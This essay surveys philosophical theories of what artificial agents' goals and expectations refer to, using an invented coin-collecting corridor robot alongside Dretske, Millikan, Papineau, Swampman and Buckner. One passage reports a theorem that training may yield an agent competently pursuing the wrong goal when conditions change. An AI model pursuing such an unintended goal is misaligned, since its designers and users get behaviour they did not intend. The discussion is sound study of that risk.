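# What the Goals and Expectations of Artificial Agents Refer To

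## Goals, expectations and what makes them about something

Artificial agents have internal states that forecast what will happen and internal states that steer them towards some outcomes and away from others. A chess program computes how likely it is to win from the current position, and a warehouse robot has a setting that keeps it heading for a particular shelf. It is natural to call the program's state an expectation about the game and the robot's state a goal about the shelf. Philosophers study what such states are about, and what makes them about it, in the theory of mental content, a part of the philosophy of mind. They developed this theory mainly for people and animals and have more recently applied it to machines.

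In 1874 the psychologist Franz Brentano proposed that mental phenomena, unlike everything else, are directed at an object. When someone sees a cab coming and steps aside, a state inside their body is about the cab in the street. Martínez (2025) points out in *Mental Representation* that calling this state a representation of the cab does not yet explain how something inside the body can be about something outside it.

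### Vehicle and content

Philosophers call what a state represents its *content*, and the physical or computational state that carries the content its *vehicle*. The printed word "coin" is a vehicle, and coins are its content. In a brain, the vehicle may be activity in a group of neurons. In an artificial neural network, it is usually a pattern of activation, a list of numbers that the network computes on the way from input to output. Nothing in a list of numbers resembles a coin, so examining the vehicle alone will not reveal the content.

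The content of the concept *dog* is dogs (or the property of being a dog), while the content of a judgement is a whole state of affairs, such as that a cab is approaching. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often use the word "features" for both, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) repeats a warning by the philosopher David Chalmers that the word blurs the difference. Strictly, the content of a goal is an outcome, such as the robot reaching a coin, but blurring the difference by calling the coin the goal's object is mostly harmless.

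Whether a state represents anything is a separate question from what it represents. Martínez notes wide agreement that river pebbles represent nothing and that some activity in the brain's visual pathways probably represents something, but dispute over many cases in between, including chemical signalling among bacteria. People also disagree about whether artificial systems represent anything. Someone who grants that a network has representations still has to explain why a given pattern of activation represents cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

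### Two directions of fit

An expectation and a goal can have the same content. One robot may expect to reach a coin, and another may have reaching a coin as its goal. Suppose neither robot reaches one. An expectation is supposed to match the world, so the first robot's expectation was wrong. The world is supposed to match a goal, so the second robot's goal is unsatisfied, and any fault lies in how things turned out. Philosophers say that expectations and goals have opposite *directions of fit*, a distinction that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* traces to Elizabeth Anscombe, John Searle and Lloyd Humberstone. Specifying the content of an expectation therefore requires specifying its correctness conditions, the circumstances in which it is correct. For a goal, it requires specifying the satisfaction conditions, the circumstances in which the goal is satisfied.

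Some states may have both directions at once. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls them pushmi-pullyu representations. A beaver's tail slap, for example, is naturally read as both a report of danger and an order to dive. In an artificial learner, too, a single number may serve as both a forecast and a guide to action, so one cannot assume that separate internal states carry its expectations and its goals.

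Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe goals as states that control rational behaviour. For example, someone with the goal of running the Boston marathon draws up a training plan, eats well and turns up on the day, because those things make success more likely. Habits also lead to action, but they are not goals and can drive behaviour that no longer makes sense. A desire may never affect behaviour at all, though this is open to dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about.

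### Reinforcement learning

Much of the debate about artificial goals concerns systems that learn by trial and error, a method called *reinforcement learning*. At each step the learner is in some *state*, which here means the situation it faces, not a condition inside it. It takes an *action* and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over the long run. Since an action may bring reward only many steps later, many of these learners also keep a *value estimate* of the total reward that will follow from a situation or an action. They usually discount delayed rewards, so that a reward one step further off counts for, say, nine tenths as much.

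In supervised learning, a teacher or data set supplies the right answer for every training example, and the system learns to reproduce those answers and extend them to new cases. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward that measures how well an action turned out but does not specify what would have been better. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that because of this difference engineers are right to call reinforcement learners "agents" but not systems trained only by supervision, since reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output is good for. Language models commonly undergo both kinds of training. They first learn to predict the next fragment of a text, with the text itself supplying the answer, and developers then train them further by reinforcement.

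The reward that designers write down for a reinforcement learner is not enough to identify its goal. The reward is a number, and Abel and Ho observe that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself.

### The corridor robot

An invented example shows how much the training leaves open. A robot with a camera can roll left or right along a corridor, one step at a time. A counter at the right-hand end gives a reward of 1 when it registers an object. Every other step earns 0, and a run ends when the robot reaches that end. The designers want a robot that collects coins, and they train it for 100 runs. In 97 runs, the object at the end is a coin. In two, it is a yellow plastic disc, which the counter also registers. In the remaining run, there is no object, and the robot gets no reward.

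By the end of training, the robot rolls straight to the right. If its value estimates are accurate averages over the 100 runs, the estimate one step from the end is 0.99. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the estimate is about 0.89 two steps from the end and 0.80 three steps from the end.

Suppose the robot's network has developed two patterns of activation. One is an expectation, which becomes active when the robot heads right and predicts what it will meet. The other is a goal, which keeps the robot rolling right. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose both were active in all 100 runs, including the empty one. At least five answers would then fit the question of what the goal is a goal for.

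| Candidate object of the goal | Runs in which the robot reached it | Runs that count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | 97 | the two disc runs and the empty run |
| Round yellow thing | 99 | the empty run |
| Right-hand end | 100 | none |
| Counter reading | 99 | the empty run |
| Reward | 99 | the empty run |

The designers would like the answer to be the coin, but it has the worst record of the five possible answers. The same choice arises for the robot's expectation. When the robot arrived and found a disc, its forecast was wrong if it was about a coin but right if it was about something round and yellow.

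### Error, indeterminacy and the limits of correlation

A theory of content must allow for *misrepresentation*, which occurs when a state is active but what it represents is not the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), many philosophers regard the capacity for error as essential to representation, since a state can only be the belief that today is sunny if it is false on days that are not sunny. The same applies to expectations, which forecast something only if they can be wrong.

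The simplest theories cannot account for error. Suppose that a state represents whatever causes it. Cats usually cause Joan's belief that there is a cat nearby, but one evening a small fox causes it. We want to say that Joan is mistaken. But on this theory, because the fox is one of the causes, the belief was about cats-or-small-foxes all along, and it was true. Anything else that caused the belief would also become part of its content, so the belief could never be false. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or" in the content. Nobody defends the theory in this crude form, as Martínez remarks of a similar version, but more careful theories still have to avoid the same problem.

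Theories of content also have to avoid *indeterminacy*, where the facts a theory relies on fit several contents equally well. Fred Dretske's example was a kind of ocean bacterium that contains tiny magnets. The magnets pull it towards magnetic north, which in its home waters is also the way down to the mud with little oxygen where it thrives. Someone who holds a bar magnet above the bacterium can lead it upwards to its death. The bacterium's history fits both the view that it misrepresented where the mud lies and the view that it correctly represented the direction of the local magnetic field. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner 2021) describes a bird with a state that, while the bird was learning to feed, correlated to differing degrees with houseflies, flies, prey, and small dark moving specks. Indeterminacy also makes it hard for a theory to account for error, since someone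 can always count the bird's snap at a speck as correct by choosing a content that fits it.

Correlation does not settle what the robot's expectation is about, even when measured carefully. Say that a state N *indicates* a feature F if the presence of N raises the probability of F, that is, if P(F | N) is greater than P(F). The robot's expectation indicates coins, because a coin follows in 97% of the runs in which the expectation is active and the robot never meets one while rolling left. But it also indicates round yellow things, the right-hand end, counter readings, reward and even plastic discs, whose probability it raises from 0 to 2%. This test therefore admits every candidate. A stricter test, which requires P(F | N) to be 1, admits only the right-hand end, because on that reading the expectation was never wrong in training. The stricter test thus gives a definite answer only by ruling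 out any error in training.

Goals make it harder to explain what an internal state is about, because a goal may never be achieved. A runner who trains for the Boston Marathon for years and never gets a place still has the goal, even though the state that guides the training has never occurred together with running the race. So what ties a goal to its object cannot simply be that the two occur together.

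Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, find the same gap in research on large networks. Engineers use "representation" for any internal encoding that a model can use. That is enough for engineering, but Landau and Keren see a problem when researchers draw conclusions about what the encodings are about. They criticize the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' proposal that large models come to arrange their inputs in similar ways because they are all approximating one underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply that similar arrangement cannot show why a state has one content and not another. They also cite work by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that the number of possible chance correlations between a model's activations and outside properties grows with the model. When they controlled for that growth, many of the reported similarities disappeared.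 This suggests that a larger network gives researchers more correlations to choose from without making it easier to tell which of them determines a state's content.

Researchers can also intervene on a network by strengthening a pattern of activation and seeing what changes. If the system then starts talking about cats or seeking them out, that is some evidence that the pattern represents cats, as Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. This is better evidence than correlation because it shows what the system uses the pattern for. It helps little in the corridor, though, because strengthening the robot's goal state would make it roll right whichever of the five readings is correct.

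### Where to look for an answer, and why it matters

Something besides correlation has to determine a state's content, and philosophers have looked for it in the agent's past, in its future, and in what the agent itself foresees. Buckner calls an account *backward-looking* if it bases content on the agent's evolutionary or learning history. On such an account, the robot's state is about whatever in those 100 runs led the learning process to make that state control rolling right. Most backward-looking accounts, including Dretske's, belong to *teleosemantics*, the family of theories that derive a state's content from its function, usually what evolution or learning selected it for. Buckner's own account is *forward-looking* and says that a state is about whatever the agent tends to track better over time as it corrects its own errors. If the robot would come to treat discs as mistakes when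 given the chance to examine them, then it was expecting coins even while it still mistook discs for them. Another account that looks ahead suits goals better than expectations. It holds that the object of a goal is the outcome that the agent both anticipates from its action and values, so the robot has a goal for coins only if it foresees a coin when it rolls right and rolls right because it values coins.

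The choice matters to the designers, who wanted a coin collector and have a robot that behaves like one, at least in this corridor. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem precisely. The paper is mainly about training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly, but part of its argument applies to goals of any kind. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are best for both under every training condition. The corridor is ambiguous between round yellow things, counter readings and reward, which were either all present or all absent in each of the 100 runs. Coins fit the definition less well, because a coin-seeker gains nothing by approaching a disc. But it loses nothing either, so rolling right every time is still a best policy for getting coins, as it is for reaching the right-hand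 end.

Friedl and colleagues then prove a result about training methods that could produce any agent that performs optimally in training. If the training environment doesn't distinguish the intended goal from one that diverges sharply from it elsewhere, such a method may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal once conditions change. The theorem shows that this can happen but gives no estimate of how often. A real training method may well favour some goals over others.

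The designers should test the robot, but they will have to interpret the results. Suppose they put a disc at the left-hand end and nothing at the right, and the robot goes for the disc. If its goal was to get coins, it mistook the disc for a coin, and a better camera may fix the problem. If its goal was to get round yellow things, it made no mistake, and the designers need to change the goal. Now suppose they fit the better camera and the robot learns to ignore discs. On a forward-looking account like Buckner's, this is evidence that the goal was about coins from the start. Someone who holds a backward-looking account can reply that the robot used to represent round yellow things and has now learned to represent something else.

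## Accounts that look back to learning history

The robot's past correlations leave too many candidates for what its expectation refers to. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske proposed that learning singles one out. He started from indication, which is common in nature. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) illustrates it with tree rings. An unusually wide fifth ring indicates that the tree grew vigorously in its fifth year, and in a dry region it may also indicate that the year was unusually rainy. Indication cannot be wrong, since a ring indicates a wet year only if the year was wet. To get from indication to representation, which allows for error, Dretske added the idea of a function.

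### How a state acquires its content

Dretske's model case is a rat in a cage with a lever and a light. Pressing the lever produces food, but only while the light is on. At first, some state in the rat's visual system comes on whenever the light does, but has no influence on its paws. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on and gets food. After enough repetitions, the visual state causes the rat to press the lever. It gains this control because it indicates that the light is on, and food depends on the light. Dretske holds that the state thereby acquires the function of indicating that the light is on, and that having this function makes it a representation. Something can have a function without fulfilling it, as a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood. If the rat's visual state comes on in the dark, it still has the function of indicating light,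 so it is in error.

Butlin states the account as three conditions: a type of internal state correlates with a feature of the environment, the system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. None of these requires a brain, and Butlin argues that an artificial image classifier can meet all three.

Lockery and Stich looked for the same pattern in real nervous systems and found a close match in the sea slug *Aplysia*, which withdraws its gill when something touches a fleshy spout called the siphon. Experimenters paired activity in one of the siphon's touch neurons with a shock to the tail. Afterwards that neuron produced a stronger withdrawal, while an unpaired touch neuron did not. Training had strengthened the existing connection between the touch neuron and the motor neuron instead of building a new one. Lockery and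 Stich do not see this as a problem for Dretske, who needs only to explain why one indicator gained control and another did not. The same applies to artificial networks, in which training mostly adjusts the strength of existing connections.

### Triggering causes and structuring causes

Dretske also brought in learning because he wanted the content of a belief to matter to what a person does. When someone walks to the kitchen for a beer, nerve impulses make their muscles contract, and a complete account of those impulses would seem to explain the walk without mentioning the belief that there is beer in the fridge.

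Dretske's solution was to distinguish two kinds of cause. Lockery and Stich describe a friend's garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The warmth bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. The rise in temperature was the *triggering cause*, the event that set the process going. The *structuring cause* was whatever led someone to wire the thermostat to the garage door instead of the furnace, perhaps a wish to cool the house, let the dog out or play a joke. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, Dretske (2004) gives the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

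In the rat, the light triggers the visual state, which triggers the pressing. A neuroscientist could describe every step without mentioning content. But explaining why that state leads to pressing rather than some other movement requires saying what the state indicated during training. Dretske concludes that the two explanations do not compete, because biological events trigger the behaviour and facts about representation explain why those events have the effects they do.

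Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, objects that content still does not help explain the behavior. The rat's state acquires its function only once it has come to cause pressing, so the function cannot explain why it came to cause pressing. The state's earlier correlation with the light explains that. A defender can answer that citing the content is a way of citing the earlier correlation, but Ludwig replies that one might as well cite the correlation directly. The objection is strong against Dretske's claim about causes but weaker against his claim about content, since the rat's state could represent the light even if its representing the light caused nothing.

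Ludwig's other main objection does threaten Dretske's account of content. Someone who believes that a colleague has insulted them may shout, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want. Learning did not connect the belief to any one movement, so it is hard to see how such a connection could have given the belief its content. Dretske's account fits a robot that does one thing in one corridor more easily than a system that uses the same state in many ways.

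### Strict and weak indication in the corridor

Suppose that training connected the robot's expectation to its wheels. That state was active on the last step of all 100 runs, as the robot reached the end of the corridor.

| Candidate object | Probability of the object, given the state | Probability of reward, given the object | Share of the 99 rewards that came with the object |
|---|---|---|---|
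| Right-hand end | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Round yellow thing | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coin | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Which of these the state indicates depends on how strong a correlation is needed for indication, and readers disagree about what Dretske requires. Ludwig takes him to require a probability of 1 under certain background conditions, while Lockery and Stich speak of strong correlation. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argued in *Indication and Adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, and Buckner draws on that paper to argue that Dretske's account faces problems on either reading.

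On the strict reading, only the right-hand end qualifies. The robot's expectation is then about a place, even though reaching that place alone brought no reward in the empty run. If the designers later leave that end empty, the robot will still go there, and its expectation will be correct. The expectation could be wrong only in new surroundings, such as a corridor where a doorway halfway along looks like the end wall through the robot's camera.

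Even this definite answer depends on luck. One of the 100 runs happened to end at a disc, which was enough to rule out coins. If all 100 had ended at a coin, all three candidates would have had a probability of 1, and the strict test could not have chosen between them.

The choice of background conditions affects whether the coin qualifies as the content. Round yellow things reach a probability of 1 if one counts only the runs with an object at the end, and coins do too if one counts only the runs in which the designers put out a coin. But someone who chooses the conditions in this way has already chosen the content by relying on the designers' intentions.

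Buckner considers the strict reading unrealistic about learning. Animals make mistakes while they learn, and the signals they learn from are rarely perfect. Learning also has no clear end. Experts keep improving for decades, so there may be no finished training period over which to measure a perfect correlation.

Dretske holds that a state's function is to indicate whichever feature explains why learning connected the state to the behaviour. Lockery and Stich test this on a bird that has learned to avoid monarch butterflies, which usually taste foul. They assume that an occasional monarch is harmless and that viceroy butterflies, which look like monarchs, taste fine. On the weak reading of "indicate", which requires only a high probability, the bird's state indicates monarchs, butterflies that are either monarchs or viceroys, and foul-tasting monarchs. Only the foul-tasting monarchs taught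 the bird to stay away, so by Dretske's rule its state represents them alone.

Lockery and Stich find this too narrow. Suppose only some of the rat's presses under the light produced food. By the same rule, its state would represent only the flashes that led to food, yet the rat has surely learned about the light. If the content instead includes everything that triggers the state, the bird is never mistaken, even when a viceroy triggers it.

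In the corridor, Dretske's rule fairly clearly makes the robot's goal round yellow things, rather than coins, as the designers want. The robot learned to roll right from 99 rewarded runs, and in all of them it reached something round and yellow. Rewards for coins alone would have taught it the same behaviour, with a value estimate of 0.97 one step from the end. Rewards for discs alone might have done so too, since even an estimate of 0.02 is higher than the 0 from never going right. A disc earned the same reward as a coin, so nothing in the learning process marks the discs as mistakes. The right-hand end is a weaker candidate because the robot also reached it without reward, though one run in 100 is slim evidence for excluding it.

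Dretske had earlier proposed a solution to a related problem. A state that indicates a distant object also indicates the light that the object reflects, so it is unclear which of the two the state represents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggested in 1986 that a creature with determinate contents must be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same object. No fixed list of images or sounds would then go with the state, and only the object would stay constant. By this standard, a robot that could also learn to recognise coins by their weight or their ring would have a better claim to represent coins than one that can only use its camera. Philosophers dispute whether the proposal works, and by 1988 Dretske appears to have dropped it as a general requirement. A similar ability is central to Buckner's own theory, which bases content on how an agent corrects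 its errors.

### What the users of a state need

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau focus less on what triggers a state than on what it is used for. Vervet monkeys in Kenya have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and they look up when they hear the eagle call. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) argues that the call means "eagle" because looking up is the appropriate response to an eagle. It would still mean this even if clouds and aeroplanes triggered most of the calls, since looking up at a cloud does a monkey no good, and the call exists today because of the times when there really was an eagle.

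The same arrangement can exist inside one animal, with the visual system as the caller and the motor system as the listener. Millikan calls the part that makes a representation its *producer* and the part that uses it its *consumer*. Papineau's general rule is that if a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and its purpose is to achieve an end E, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B brings about E. The rule does not depend on how often C holds when R is active, so it avoids the choice between strict and weak indication.

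In the robot's case, R is the expectation, B is rolling right, and the consumer is the steering system that drives the wheels. The rule's result depends on the end E.

Training strengthened the connection because rolling right led to readings on the counter, so one natural choice for E is a counter reading. C is then the presence of something the counter registers. Reaching the right-hand end cannot be C, because it does not ensure a reading, but the content can still include that end as the object's location. For Millikan, a beaver's tail slap represents danger at the place and time of the slap, and the robot's state could likewise represent a countable object *here, now*.

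Papineau's rule can distinguish between candidates that coincided throughout training. Round yellow things and things that the counter registers coincided in all 100 runs. But if the counter works by weight, the objects' weight ensured success and their colour was incidental. An engineer could find out by opening the counter. The rule doesn't single out coins, however, because a disc also ensures a reading.

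If E is instead collecting coins, which the designers built the robot to do, then C is the presence of a coin, and the robot's expectation was wrong in three of the 100 runs. One might also say that the steering system's purpose is to get the robot to the right-hand end, in which case C is only that the way is clear.

Papineau faces a similar choice with a frog that snaps at passing insects. The snap catches an insect, the insect fills the stomach, nutrients reach the blood, and the frog lives to reproduce. Evolution favoured all of these effects, but Papineau chooses the first because it is the one specific to the prey-catching system. If the stomach fails to digest an insect, the prey-catching system has still done its job. Its specific function is therefore to catch insects, and the state that guides the snap represents an insect.

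The same reasoning excludes some of the candidates in the robot's case. If the counter breaks, the steering system has still done its job, which is a reason to exclude counter readings and reward. But if someone has taken the coin away, the steering system has arguably still done its job by taking the robot to the end of the corridor, so the right-hand end is a candidate again. It remains one even though training would never have favoured rolling right if there had never been anything there. Similarly, evolution would never have favoured catching insects if insects had never nourished a frog, yet Papineau does not conclude that the frog's state represents nourishment.

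Papineau's rule therefore narrows the candidates considerably once the end is settled. Where an animal has desires, he takes the end from them. The function of a desire for water is to get water into the body, and beliefs that guide drinking represent whatever makes the drinking succeed. Applying this to the robot would require first determining what its goal refers to, which is just as uncertain.

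Critics also object that what is useful need not be true. Papineau considers the suggestion that most people overrate their social standing, and that this false belief benefits them by making them more enterprising. He answers that such a belief both keeps up morale and guides people towards whatever they currently want. The second function fixes the belief's content, and the belief has to be true to serve it. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest for the prize money needs to be popular to win. An artificial learner whose forecasts were too high might likewise explore more and end up with more reward. Papineau's answer would apply to it as long as it also used the forecasts to choose its actions.

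Not everyone in this tradition puts the consumer first. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called the kimu, whose only predators, the snorf, hunt them in a valley at dawn. A mutation makes some kimu notice red things and approach them, so they climb the hill to see the sunrise, which takes them away from the snorf. On Papineau's rule, the state that sends them uphill represents safety from snorf. Pietroski thinks it obviously represents red, since the kimu might walk up to a red flag in a crowd of snorf. Papineau replies that this seems obvious only if we imagine the kimu using their vision for many other purposes, and that his rule could then also give the answer "red".

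According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karen Neander holds that the state in question represents red. On her theory, a sensory state represents the feature its producer has the function of responding to. The robot's camera cannot detect weight, so the robot's state does not represent things heavy enough for the counter. It might represent round yellow things, but it was also active in the empty run, so it may have been responding to the end wall all along.

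### Swampman and copied networks

If content comes from history, a thing without a history has no content. Donald Davidson introduced the best-known example in 1987. By chance, particles in a swamp come together as a physical duplicate of Davidson, called Swampman. Friends and family notice no difference. Yet neither evolution nor learning shaped any part of him, so on the standard versions of teleosemantics he has no beliefs or desires, and none of his thoughts are true or false. Many people find this hard to accept. Ludwig raises a similar objection to Dretske. If you learned that you had existed for exactly five minutes, you would still feel able to explain what you had just done by citing your reasons.

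Some defenders of teleosemantics deny that intuition is a good guide here. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, explains their reasoning with the example of a swamp duplicate of a man having a heart attack. The duplicate would clutch its chest as the man does, but nothing would be wrong with its heart, because nothing had ever given that organ a function. If beliefs can be false only because they too have a function, Swampman's states cannot be false beliefs, or beliefs at all. Millikan and Neander think a Swampman with thoughts is like water that is not H₂O, which people could imagine in 1700 even though it was never possible.

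Papineau concedes that Swampman might have thoughts, but takes teleosemantics to be a claim about what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Peter Schulte objects that a theory reducing content to selection history cannot allow even a possible case of content without that history. Bence Nanay avoids the problem by defining function without reference to history. On his view, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes have functions just as anyone else's do.

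A copied network, like Swampman, has no learning history of its own, but it was copied from a network that does. Suppose the designers load the trained robot's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, into a second robot that has never been in a corridor. The second robot behaves like the original from its first step. It has its weights because the first robot had them, and the first robot had them because they earned reward. Swampman resembles Davidson only by coincidence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the case expressly rules out copying by a machine. Millikan holds that a new item can derive functions from the mechanism that produced it, so the copy can plausibly inherit the original's contents. This result is welcome because developers commonly train a network once and run many copies.

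Dretske's own position is stricter, because he thought a system had to learn for itself. Butlin notes that Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in artificial neural networks. A trained network is both artificial and a product of learning, though a copy of it has the results of learning without having done the learning itself. The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked why learning should be necessary when evolution or design can set up the same connections. A possible reply, which Butlin calls unsatisfying, is that thermostats and some plants would otherwise count as agents. That reply is about agency, and a state may be able to represent something without belonging to an agent.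 In Dretske's example of a thermostat, the metal strip has the function of indicating temperature because an engineer chose it for that purpose.

Weights that someone sets by hand may get their function as the thermostat does, from the designer's purpose. Suppose an engineer works out weights for finding coins and happens to write down exactly the numbers that the trained robot has. If the engineer's purpose gives the state its function, the hand-built robot represents coins, while the trained robot, on the reading that best fits its rewards, represents round yellow things. When both roll up to a plastic disc, only the hand-built one has made a mistake, although the two are identical inside. Someone who believes that content depends on history can accept this, just as a real banknote and a perfect forgery can be physically identical. But it means that the designers could not tell from the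 weights alone which kind of robot they had.

The true counterpart of Swampman is a network whose weights are correct by accident. This will practically never happen with a large network, but it could easily happen in the corridor, where the task is very simple. If a single weight decides whether the robot rolls left or right, and someone sets it at random, there is an even chance that the robot will roll right every time. Papineau's reply that there are no Swampmen in the actual world is less convincing here, since anyone could easily build this robot. But it is not hard to accept that such a simple robot represents nothing.

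Lalor takes a middle position. He still requires a history, in the sense of a cause that keeps the relevant structures in place because they match the surroundings, but he thinks it can be extremely short. Suppose that just after Swampman appears, his hand begins to move as if to wave away a fly. He soon stops if there is no fly, but if there is one, he follows it with his eyes and keeps waving. Lalor holds that from then on his states are about the fly. If something moved Swampman from planet to planet before he could finish looking at anything, his states would be about nothing. The randomly set robot might meet a condition of this kind if its designers watched it reach a few coins and decided to leave the weight alone.

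### Optimised to reflect

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski, in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, puts less emphasis on biology and holds that a thing means what it has been optimised to reflect. On this view, evolution is one optimiser among several. It optimised people, people optimised the gradient-descent algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training, and that algorithm optimised the language model. Optimisation, unlike correlation, has a direction. A map and a city correlate equally with each other, but the map is about the city because someone drew it to match the city.

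Lies pose a difficulty because a liar who says the sun is green has not fitted the sentence to a green sun. Demski answers that the sentence gets its meaning from a wider process, in which a whole society keeps words meaningful by discouraging lies and correcting people who misuse words.

On this view, Swampman's thoughts can still count as optimised. When James Diacoumis, a reader, objected that no process had ever optimised them, Demski distinguished two senses of the word. A thing is historically optimised if some optimiser shaped it. It is structurally optimised if one can predict it well by assuming that it serves a purpose, whatever its past. For example, one can predict many of a chess grandmaster's moves by assuming that the grandmaster is trying to win, and many of Swampman's thoughts by assuming that they fit the world around him.

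Structural optimisation counts too many things as meaningful. Drifting gas will at some point form the shape "1+1=2" somewhere in the universe, and Demski accepts that on the structural version this would mean something. Diacoumis would exclude the gas by requiring a producer and a consumer with the right causal roles, which Swampman has and the gas does not. But Diacoumis concedes that without a history it may be unclear which consumer counts. Demski thinks the choice between the two versions depends on which cases one wants to include, and he considers the discussion too loose for firm conclusions.

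The copied robot counts as optimised on both versions, but the randomly set robot counts only on the structural one. Even if it counts as optimised, that does not settle what it represents. A learning history at least contains facts that can favour one candidate over another, such as the two discs that earned reward. The randomly set robot has no such history, so the only evidence is its structure and behaviour, and assuming that it is built to find coins predicts its behaviour in the corridor no better than assuming that it is built to find round yellow things.

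Demski also suggests how an account that requires a history could still allow Swampman to think. His thoughts might mean nothing when he first appears, but his brain would immediately start adjusting them to what he saw, and would soon have optimised them itself. A robot with randomly set weights could acquire contents in the same way, but only if its weights kept changing as it learned. What it came to represent would depend on how it adjusted when coins and discs began to have different results.

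## Accounts that look ahead to the correction of errors

Buckner's forward-looking theory bases a state's content on the adjustments an agent makes in response to its own errors. Suppose a birdwatcher mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck, waits in vain for it to quack, and looks more carefully next time. The birdwatcher is learning to tell ducks from decoys, so the state that the decoy triggered was already about ducks.

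These accounts look ahead because learning keeps changing what a state responds to. The birdwatcher's state responds to one mixture of shapes, colours and sounds today and will respond to a different mixture next week. Its past and present correlations therefore give no fixed answer about what it refers to, but the direction of change may.

Suppose a state N currently indicates a bundle of features F in an environment E. Learning from errors may revise N by changing which features trigger it. The content of N is the property F⁺ that N would very probably come to indicate better in E if this learning worked properly. The revision need not happen. A birdwatcher who never sees another decoy still has a state about ducks, because learning from further errors would very probably make it indicate ducks better. Buckner leaves open how strongly a state must correlate with a property to indicate it,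 since few candidates for the content remain once learning has gone as far as it can.

He does not offer this as a theory of all content. Evolution may give a frog's states one kind of content, and simple reward learning, as Dretske described it, may give a rat's states another. Agents that predict their own inputs and learn from the errors gain a richer kind in addition to these, and language and social life may add another.

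### How a predictive network revises its states

Buckner sets supervised learning aside because the teacher must already know what the network's states are supposed to be about. He turns instead to Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's model of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The model is a *predictive autoencoder*, a network that learns to forecast its next input, which then serves as the right answer.

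The inputs are signals from all the senses. Other parts of the brain have already processed them, so each signal indicates something fairly simple, such as a shape or a sound. The network passes the signals through a hidden layer to an output layer, which forecasts the next set of signals. When those arrive, the network computes the distance between them and the forecast. Backpropagation then adjusts the connections, working backwards through the layers, to make similar errors less likely. The vehicles of content are clusters of similar activation patterns in the hidden layer.

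When two patterns predict different outcomes, learning makes their representations more distinct. Gluck and Myers call this *predictive differentiation*. The psychologist William James described something similar when he learned to tell claret from Burgundy. The wines tasted almost the same to him at first, but trying to predict their labels taught him which slight differences mattered.

An opposing pressure, *redundancy compression*, merges patterns that predict the same outcomes. The hidden layer has fewer units than the input layer, so the network cannot keep a separate pattern for every input. Patterns have to share units, and adjusting one disturbs others. Merging redundant patterns frees some units and lowers the total error. James doubted that we would ever tell coldness from wetness if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold. Merging can also be sudden, as when Oedipus discovers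 that Jocasta is his mother. Buckner suggests that surprise speeds up learning in such cases by releasing acetylcholine, a chemical that makes connections in the brain easier to change.

Over time, the clusters settle on groups of features that reliably occur together, such as a duck's feathers, quack and habit of floating. A settled arrangement is an *attractor*, and its *basin* is the set of arrangements from which learning leads to it, much as a ball released anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom. A revision that brings a state nearer to the attractor reduces errors and tends to last. One that takes it further away produces more errors, which lead to more revisions. Buckner expects most attractors in simple animals to correspond to natural kinds, such as species. A state has its content once it is well inside a basin, which may be long before learning is complete, if it ever is.

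Buckner sees an advantage in the fact that misrepresentation now has effects, since errors drive the revisions. Ludwig objected to Dretske that earlier correlations, not content, do all the explaining, and a similar objection could still apply here. The mismatch between forecast and input adjusts the connections, and one can describe that mismatch without mentioning ducks. But the content helps anyone studying the agent predict where a long series of adjustments will end.

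### The frog and the child

A frog snaps at small pellets as readily as at flies. Fodor noted that he too sometimes swatted at a mere appearance of a fly, but that he could recover from the mistake, whereas frogs would go on forever. If a frog would never learn to stop, no matter how many pellets it snapped at, then no series of revisions leads from its present state to one that picks out flies rather than pellets, and the state lacks the kind of content that error correction provides. Buckner sums this up as "fool me once, shame on you; fool me indefinitely, shame on my contents". The state may still have a simpler content from evolution, which Papineau and Neander were trying to identify.

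His example of an agent that can recover is his three-year-old daughter, who saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. She had never been any better at telling cats from tigers, so no earlier period of accurate use could make her state about cats. She already knew that cats have fur, whiskers and a tail, and the natural explanation of her remark is that she thought the tiger looked like a cat, though one could instead say that her state was about cats-or-tigers and that she was right. Children who make this mistake nearly always learn the difference, so on the forward-looking account her state was about cats even at the zoo.

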